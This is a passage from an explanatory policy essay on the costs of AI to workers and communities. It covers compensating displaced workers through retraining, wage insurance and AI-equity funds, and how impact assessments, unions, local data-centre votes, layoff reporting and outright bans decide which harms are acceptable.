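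The results are hard to interpret. A 2012 evaluation for the government found that participants were still earning less than similar laid-off workers after four years, partly because they had spent time in training instead of work. "Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?" (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, is more positive. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled its case. Hyman used this variation to estimate that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and jobs, reports that a recent review found the evidence limited but the approach worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI.

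"Demonstrably" is a hard condition to meet. In the earlier example of the two insurers, 40 clerks lost their jobs because their employer's rival had bought AI. Trade assistance covered similar workers, whose employers had lost sales to imports. An AI version could cover the clerks too, but while customs officers record imports, nobody records how much of an insurer's work AI has done.

*Wage insurance* pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover that loss. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in their next job rather than to time unemployed. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for people aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the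 new job paid no more than $50,000. Someone who went from $50,000 to $38,000 would lose $24,000 over two years and get $10,000 of it back.

In "Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers" (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the scheme's age limit. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The scheme paid for itself, because the government collected more income tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. Anthropic recommends wage insurance but notes that the evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging.

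Even a good wage insurance scheme pays nothing to people who can't find a job, so it wouldn't cover many of the young people whom employers in occupations exposed to AI are no longer hiring.

### Retraining in 56 experiments

Retraining is the most popular answer to job losses from AI. In 2026 Anthropic published a review of the evidence by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company. They combined 56 American studies that offered training places at random. On average, an offer cost about $13,000 and raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year. The government got back more than half the cost through higher taxes and lower benefits, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

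At these averages, training all 10,000 complaints staff in the earlier example would cost $130 million. It would help another 200 to 300 of them find work and raise the group's earnings by only $10 million a year, compared with a loss of $500 million. The real result could well be worse. Work Shift notes that most people in the studies were young or on low incomes, and trained for jobs such as nursing aide or welder. An experienced professional might need years of study to get back to a previous salary.

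A few programmes did much better, raising earnings by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. They selected applicants carefully and asked local employers what to teach. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because good relationships with employers take years to build. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend expanding the best programmes now and measuring the results.

Other recent research is slightly more encouraging. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) describes a study in which displaced workers benefited from training even in occupations at risk of automation. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, found that American programmes could help vulnerable workers recover their wages but were poorly equipped to move large numbers of people between industries. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes had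 the highest success rate.

A trial can also make a programme look better than it is. If a trained worker gets a job that an untrained one would otherwise have had, this counts as a success in the trial even though total employment hasn't changed. In 2013 Bruno Crépon and his colleagues tested for this in France by varying the share of young, educated jobseekers who got help in each area. They found that those who got help gained partly at the expense of those who didn't. This problem would probably be worse after large layoffs, when many people are competing for the same vacancies.

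Anthropic concluded in its review that existing programmes would probably fall short. This makes the review more credible, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in reassuring people about job losses.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In its June 2026 Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic links its proposals mainly to the American unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would pay |
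|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff | Government; AI companies might contribute shares to the accounts |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, basic payments for people who exhaust them, help for badly affected industries | Government, partly through existing payroll taxes on employers |
| Above past peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps through a basic income or a public fund that owns AI shares | Undecided; options include taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

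The accounts would extend a new federal scheme that invests money for children from birth. Anthropic wants them eventually to cover all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in exposed occupations. It admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. Anthropic wants to start early because the money needs time to grow. At 6% a year, $1,000 takes 18 years to reach about $2,850.

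At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that make all firms displace workers more slowly. It is least certain about the worst case, where it suggests gradually making benefits the same for everyone, because it is hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to their former earnings.

Unemployment is a sensible trigger for spending meant to stabilise the economy, but a translator who loses her only client is just as badly off if most other people still have jobs. The American labour force is about 170 million, so about 8.5 million more people would have to become unemployed to raise the rate from 5% to 10%. The 10,000 complaints staff would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and other signs, but doesn't say what level of any of them should trigger more help.

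The weakness matters most for young people. If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would make basic payments to people who can't find a first job after searching for some time. Those payments would suit the graduates employers aren't hiring now, but unemployment is far below 10%.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, is working on an alternative called "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when an occupation changes broadly. If demand for translators collapsed, translators could claim even during an economic boom, without having to prove which AI model had replaced them. The project is one of 14 that OpenAI is funding, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

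Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the measures it recommends, and in the framework it promises to pay its "fair share" without giving a figure. It has committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship for people early in their careers. OpenAI's 14 projects share $1 million, plus computing credits. The research may lead to better policies, but it doesn't provide an income for people who have already lost work.

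### Shares in AI companies

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed ideas that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "intentionally early and exploratory". They include robot taxes and safety nets that expand automatically (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). Fortune (2026) also reports proposals for incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, a four-day week without a pay cut, and a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth.

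The companies have since become more specific about how much equity they would give. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says OpenAI has reportedly offered between 1% and 5% of its equity to start the fund, so that taxpayers would not have to. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

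*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in stock to the fund. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. A 5% dividend on the fund's estimated $7 trillion would pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that the bill is unlikely to pass.

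By comparison, 5% of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, everyone would get about $7.

Shares have one advantage as insurance. If AI replaces a lot of labour, AI companies' profits should rise as wages fall, so the fund would be worth most when people needed it most. If AI disappoints, the fund would be worth little, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI. Sanders's office is only partly right to claim that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. Taxpayers wouldn't have invested any money, but if share prices halved, so would the fund and eventually the dividend.

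Critics object to public ownership for opposite reasons. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want a fund as insurance against regulation, among other things. A government that owns 5% of a company has a reason to protect its share price. This conflict of interest would be stronger under Sanders's plan, because voters would come to depend on dividends from the companies that the commission was supposed to restrain.

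### Winners who could pay and winners who do

A change can be efficient in Calabresi and Melamed's sense if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, as with the publisher and the translator. The complaints software fails even that test, because the company and its customers gain $400 million while workers lose $500 million. If the company and its customers gained $650 million instead, they could fully compensate the workers and still be $150 million better off.

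Paying compensation also has costs. If the government raises the $500 million through taxes that discourage some work and investment, and this loses the economy 30 cents for each dollar raised, the full cost is $650 million and no gain is left. Generous payments can also encourage people to stay in a shrinking occupation, which is one reason wage insurance covers only half the drop in pay.

In "Property, Utility, and Fairness" (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman suggested comparing two costs. *Settlement costs* are what it takes to find the losers, value their losses and pay them. *Demoralisation costs* arise when people see losses go uncompensated, which distresses them and makes them less willing to work or invest. Suppose the release has a net gain of $150 million, settlement would cost $60 million and demoralisation would cost $90 million. By Michelman's test, the release should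 go ahead and the government should compensate the workers, because settlement would cost less than demoralisation. If the net gain were less than $60 million, it would not cover either cost, and Michelman would reject the release.

The table applies the existing schemes and proposals to one worker who earned $50,000 a year. Going by research on mass layoffs, that worker might lose about $70,000 over the long run, even in a healthy economy. The table ignores interest and assumes, generously, that the average gain from training lasts ten years.

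| Payment or gain | Over ten years | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit at half pay for six months | $12,500 | Employers, through payroll taxes |
| Wage insurance at the old American maximum | $10,000 | Taxpayers |
| Average gain from retraining | $10,000 | Taxpayers, who fund the course |
| Dividend under Sanders's plan | Just over $10,000 | Shareholders of large AI companies |
| Dividend from 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | About $75 | That company's shareholders |

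Together these come to about $43,000, or three-fifths of the $70,000 loss, and few people would qualify for all of them. Equal dividends may be a good way to share the gains from AI, but they are an expensive way to compensate the people it displaces, because most recipients will have lost nothing. To make up the whole loss through equal payments to everyone, the government would have to spend about $24 trillion, more than three times the value of Sanders's fund.

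People can be compensated without proof of which company harmed them. American coal miners with black lung disease claim first from the mining company responsible. If nobody can identify that company, or it has gone out of business, a federal trust fund pays instead, using money mainly from a tax on each ton of coal. A similar fund could pay displaced translators from a levy on all AI companies, although it would be harder for officials to confirm that someone lost a job because of AI than it is for doctors to diagnose black lung. The levy would also have to be high enough to cover the claims. The coal tax has not covered the black lung fund's costs, and the fund owes the Treasury billions of dollars.

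## Who should decide that a cost is acceptable?

Compensation deals with a harm after somebody has decided to cause it. In a company's risk assessment, the board makes that decision, and it may never meet the people who will be harmed. Planners, human rights lawyers and trade unions make such decisions in other ways, several of which suit harms that everyone expects.

### What an impact assessor asks

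An *impact assessment* is a study of an activity's expected effects, done before anyone approves it. A risk assessor asks what could go wrong at a data centre. An impact assessor also asks what effects the data centre will have if it runs as planned, so electricity use, water use and noise are among the first things they consider.

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive is typical. It requires the developer to describe the project's likely significant effects, the reasonable alternatives it studied, and the project's combined effects with other existing or approved projects. The developer must also say how it will avoid, prevent or reduce the harm and, if possible, offset what remains.

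Combined effects matter most for harms that build up. Suppose a district's wells can supply 5 billion litres a year, and farms and towns already take 4.2 billion. Four companies each plan a data centre that needs 300 million litres a year. Each could truthfully report that its data centre would bring total use to 4.5 billion litres, well within the limit, but all four would bring it to 5.4 billion. Four separate risk assessments might each miss this shortage, but an assessor who has to add up the projects will find it.

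The order in which a company must consider remedies also matters. It could avoid most of the water use with air cooling, reduce it with treated waste water, or offset it by paying farmers to mend leaking irrigation pipes. Paying the farmers may be the cheapest option, but the water saved is the hardest to check. If the company has to consider avoidance first, it must at least explain why it didn't choose air cooling.

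### The mule deer of Sandy Butte

The main weakness of impact assessment is that a bad result may change nothing. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a permit for a ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had studied the effects properly, it could have approved the resort under the Act even if the whole herd would be lost.

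In 2025 the court narrowed what the study must cover, in a case about an 88-mile railway for crude oil in Utah. It told judges to defer to agencies and said the agency did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, because those were separate projects. Many private data centres need no federal study, because the Act applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, such as whether to grant a permit or lease land.

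California's law goes further by barring a city from approving a project that would do significant environmental harm unless the city adopts feasible measures that would substantially reduce it. If serious harm remains, the city can still approve the project, but it must give its reasons in a written "statement of overriding considerations". This comes closer than anything in a risk framework to a formal procedure for accepting a harm. Officials have to name the harm, admit that it will happen and say what they think outweighs it. Voters can then judge them on the decision, and opponents can challenge the reasons in court.

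No comparable study is required before an AI model is released. Schön and colleagues propose compulsory life-cycle assessments before a model's release, its large-scale deployment or a major expansion of infrastructure, with a test that weighs the social benefits against the harm to the environment and to justice. They also want independent checks to replace companies' own reports.

The proposal would be easier to apply to data centres than to models. A data centre has a site, a grid connection and a known size, whereas a model's yearly electricity use depends heavily on what people ask it to do. An assessor could still estimate a range for that use before the model's release and correct it a year later.

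### Potential and actual impacts

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should prevent or mitigate potential harms and remedy those that have already happened. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011. They are not binding, but many governments and companies use them.

A harm that is certain but hasn't happened yet counts as potential, so the company's first duty is to prevent it, even when the company is sure the project would cause it. A data centre's owner who knows that villagers' wells will run dry can't treat the loss as settled and go straight to calculating compensation. The commentary on the principles also says that good works elsewhere don't make up for a failure to respect rights. That is stricter than environmental assessment, where planting a wood in one valley may offset the loss of a wood in another.

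The EU wrote this distinction into law in its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It requires companies to prevent or mitigate potential harms to human rights and the environment, end or minimise actual ones, and provide a remedy for those they cause. An amendment in 2025 postponed these duties, and another in early 2026 removed some of them, restricted the rest to the largest companies and delayed them until July 2029.

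| | As adopted in 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rule | Left to national law |

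Even a company large enough to fall under the directive would owe nothing for most of the harms discussed here. The directive covers water use that deprives people of safe drinking water, so a data centre that dried up a village's wells could qualify. It protects workers' rights to fair conditions, but not a right to keep a job that software can do. It also covers a company's suppliers and some of its distributors, but not what customers do with its products, so if a bank buys a model and dismisses 2,000 clerks, the developer has no duty towards them.

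### "Publicly acceptable" job losses

One proposal does cover those clerks. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) set out a method for assessing AI systems. They wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, for the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights. A project team begins by answering a long questionnaire. If its system will replace human labour, the team has to say whether it will plan in public to ensure that any job loss is "publicly acceptable" and to manage any related harm.

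This is the right question for an accepted cost, because it concerns how other people judge the harm and assumes that the harm may well occur. The scoring is much weaker than the question. A team that does not intend to do any such planning gets a "moderate modifiable risk factor", meaning a middling problem that it could fix. The team must then pay special attention to dignity and working conditions in the next stage and include a public plan in its final case for the system. Failing to plan for significant environmental damage is a "major" factor. If a system could harm people's dignity and gives them no way to opt out, the form prints "STOP", but the team can still continue with the questionnaire.

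The form is also stricter with a team that is unsure about the job losses than with one that answers no, which can carry on. The unsure team must find out whether the losses would be publicly unacceptable "before taking any further steps".

Leslie and colleagues recommend seeking expert and stakeholder input on whether the losses are acceptable, but they do not say how many people, or which ones, must accept them. A national survey might find support for cheaper insurance that a survey of claims clerks would not. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people differ in which uses of AI they accept and in how they reason about them, with some reasoning from rules instead of weighing costs and benefits. It recommends involving a range of stakeholders, particularly where AI enters the workplace, but leaves open whether those stakeholders can say no.

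### What writers, actors and works councils can refuse

Some workers have bargained for and won a say in which costs are acceptable. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike still allowed studios to use AI, but a studio could not require a writer to use it, had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated, and could not use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit.

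The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year. Its members gained the right to refuse a digital replica of themselves, and a studio that wanted one had to describe the intended use and pay for it. To use a synthetic performer who resembled nobody in particular, a studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, so an individual actor could not stop one from taking a part.

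The union's 2025 contract for video games lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep using the replicas of striking performers, and the union would lose much of the bargaining power that won performers the right to consent.

German employees have a more permanent arrangement. They can elect a works council, which must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. In firms with more than 20 employees, the council can also demand negotiations over large redundancies. It can't stop the redundancies, but it can usually force the employer to adopt a *social plan* with severance pay or retraining.

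Works councils' veto over technology has limits too. In 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a browser, so the employer could not see what they did and the council had no monitoring to veto.

Communities can also bargain through a *community benefit agreement*, in which a developer makes enforceable promises to local groups in return for their support or their agreement not to fight the project. In 2001 a Los Angeles coalition negotiated one over an entertainment district next to the Staples Center arena, and the developer promised affordable housing, local hiring and money for parks. The coalition had no legal veto, but its support was valuable because the developer needed the city's approval and wanted to avoid delay.

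| Group | Could refuse | Could not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | To use AI tools | A studio's use of AI elsewhere |
| Hollywood actors | A replica of themselves | Synthetic performers |
| German works councils | Technology that monitors staff, subject to conciliation | Redundancies, though they can usually force a social plan |
| Community coalitions | Their support | The project itself |

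The twelve translators have none of these powers. They are freelancers, so they have no works council, and in the United States freelancers who jointly refuse to work below a certain price may break competition law. Graduates looking for a first job are in an even weaker position, because unions and works councils answer to people who already have jobs. A council might accept a hiring freeze to save its members from dismissal, which is sensible for the members but shifts the loss to people the council doesn't represent.

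### The local votes of November 2026

American voters refused more directly on 3 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters in ten states sided against data centres in all but one of 41 local measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Local ballot measures on data centers differed in what they let people refuse. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for the year by late September, 31 of which residents had put on the ballot by petition. Nine of the 38 were advisory, so officials could ignore the result, and the other 29 were binding. The measures ranged from outright bans and temporary moratoria to decisions on a single project or the zoning of one piece of land. Some required a further public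 vote before any future project.

Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's plan for a data centre there of up to 1.4 gigawatts. A recall punishes officials for accepting a cost on residents' behalf, but it doesn't by itself cancel the project.

Whole states may soon refuse data centres too. Stanciuc reports that Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after calling for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The outgoing governor had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

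Voters had several complaints. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes anger over public money, including a Texas sales tax exemption for data centres projected to cost close to $3.3 billion. People who object to the exemption might accept a data centre that paid its taxes, but those who object to the turbines would not.

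### Should one town be able to refuse?

The obvious objection to local vetoes is that voters bear the costs while most of the people who benefit live elsewhere. Suppose a data centre is worth $20 million a year to its owner and users, after their own expenses, and does $600 of harm a year to each of a town's 5,000 households, or $3 million in total. If the town refuses, society loses a net $17 million a year. If every town reasons the same way, no data centre is built, even for the towns that want to use one.

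A veto doesn't have to end like that, because the company could offer each household $1,000 a year. This would total $5 million and still leave $15 million for the company and its users. A town with a veto can demand such a payment, which it couldn't do if the state imposed the project.

Offering payment can reduce support, though. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss district whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository, and about half said yes. When the offer included compensation, support fell to about a quarter. Some people seem to have been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty but not in exchange for money.

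Experience with nuclear waste also suggests that a local veto can help a project. Finnish law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent repository. In the United States, the governor of Nevada objected to a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overruled him. Opposition continued, a later administration stopped the project, and the country still has no permanent repository for the waste it was meant to hold. The comparison doesn't prove that the veto made the difference, because Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station and knew the industry, but it does show that overruling local people isn't always quicker.

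A local vote is also an imperfect measure of consent among those who suffer most. If a data centre costs four farms $50,000 a year each but saves each of the 5,000 households $100 in local taxes, it will probably win the vote easily even if the farmers oppose it. A right to compensation would protect the farmers better than a vote. People in the next county who breathe the power station's smoke would not get a vote.

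A town also can't decide how much computing a country needs. Edgewater's ban may only move a data centre to another town. Some voters may want fewer data centres everywhere because they want AI to slow down. In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A national legislature can act on a wish to slow AI, but a series of zoning disputes would set the pace haphazardly.

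The objection is therefore strong against giving towns the last word on power lines or national capacity, but weaker against a vote on a single site, where the noise and lost water are local and the company can usually build elsewhere. State governments sometimes overrule towns when the wider need is great enough, as Michigan has let its regulators do for large wind and solar farms since 2024. A state that does this for data centres should at least have to give its reasons in writing, as a Californian city must.

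### Asking employers to report AI layoffs

People can't refuse or bargain over a harm they don't know about. In November 2025, US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The count of unfilled vacancies would be the most valuable, because layoff figures don't include those jobs.

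New York State has tried a simpler version. Since March 2025, employers filing a mass layoff notice with the state have had to say whether automation was a reason. Journalists reported in early 2026 that none of roughly 160 companies had said yes. Yet at the time, employers across the country were publicly blaming AI for many of their job cuts. The two groups of companies are different, but managers may be more willing to blame AI when speaking to investors than when reporting to a government that might tax or regulate it.

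Even honest reports from employers would miss indirect losses, such as those of the 40 clerks whose employer lost customers to a rival that used AI. The reports are therefore more useful for showing which occupations are changing than for adding up total losses.

### Why companies avoid writing costs down

Any duty to disclose a harm conflicts with a strong incentive to leave no record of it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi tested this incentive in 2000 with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about a car accident and decided whether to award punitive damages, which punish a company and are added to the victim's compensation. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save and decided against it.

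Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Companies that used a higher value of life in their analysis faced larger penalties. Viscusi thinks the number served as an anchor. A juror who hears that a company valued a life at several million dollars may feel that a penalty has to be at least that large to hurt. Viscusi emphasises in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) that mock jurors punished a company even when it had used the same method and value of life as the government's own safety regulator.

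Real juries have acted similarly. Viscusi describes a 1999 case in which a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over passengers burned in a Chevrolet fire, partly because the company had analysed the cost of preventing such fires. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

These verdicts don't always show that juries punish good analysis. In a 1973 memo that became notorious in lawsuits over the Ford Pinto, Ford's staff estimated that an $11 change to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths by fire. They used the regulator's value of about $200,000 per death and put the total benefit at $49.5 million. The US Department of Transportation later used $9.1 million per life, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices. At that value, preventing the deaths alone was worth more than $300 million, so the change was clearly worth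 making. People angry about the memo had reason to object to the value it placed on a life as well as to the calculation itself.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts the experimental result but questions Viscusi's explanation, which relies partly on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an accident was once it has happened. MacCoun replies that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, whether or not the company had done an analysis, so hindsight alone can't explain the difference. Some jurors may simply believe that a company shouldn't trade other people's lives against its own costs.

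That reading makes the result harder to dismiss, because a company that weighs its customers' safety against its profits doesn't bear the risk itself, unlike a person deciding whether to pay more for a safer car. Still, punishing companies for making the calculation doesn't remove the trade-off, since a company that never calculates also sells cars with some risk of fire.

Punishing companies in court for analysing risks may reduce safety. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that American carmakers gave up systematic safety analysis because courts had treated it so harshly. When GM investigated a faulty ignition switch linked to 13 deaths, its 315-page report mentioned no safety study of the switch. Officials had learned to avoid the word "defect", and staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to act when nobody intended to. Other causes may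 explain this culture just as well, but a company that is afraid to put its mistakes in writing will have trouble finding them.

An AI company has similar reasons to be vague. If it writes down that its wells will dry out four farms, the farmers and its insurer can use the document against it. A forecast of job losses is less dangerous in court, but it would attract press attention. A labour ministry would find an estimate that one particular product would displace 10,000 complaints staff in a year far more useful than a general warning about displacement, but the company would take a far greater risk by publishing it.

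Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that carry out risk analyses. A broad protection would also help a company that foresaw a serious harm and hid it. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting only analyses that a company gives to a regulator before it acts. They could also require the analysis, as environmental law does for large projects. If every developer had to file an estimate, having one would no longer suggest unusual callousness, and a company without one would have to explain why.

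### When the answer should be no

Some harms should not go to a vote, a negotiation or a cost-benefit test. The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI outright. These bans, which have applied since February 2025, include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, and using software to infer employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

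Emotion recognition at work shows why a ban can be better than consent. Suppose a call centre wants to score its staff's mood from their voices all day. The intrusion is certain, because the software's purpose is to monitor everyone. If the employer asked each worker to agree, few people who need the job would feel free to refuse. If it paid them $20 a month to agree, the poorest workers would be the first to give up their privacy. A ban would protect all of them, and nobody would have to risk their job by refusing.

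The case for a ban is strongest when the harm is serious, the people affected can't freely refuse, and few legitimate uses would be lost. The AI Act doesn't apply this reasoning everywhere. For example, it prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so a regulator still has to estimate probability and severity before applying the ban.

Replacing workers and using electricity don't generally meet these conditions, since banning either would also stop a great deal of useful work, but particular cases can. For example, a gas turbine that would push air pollution around a school above a legal health limit should not run, no matter how much compensation the data centre offers the parents.
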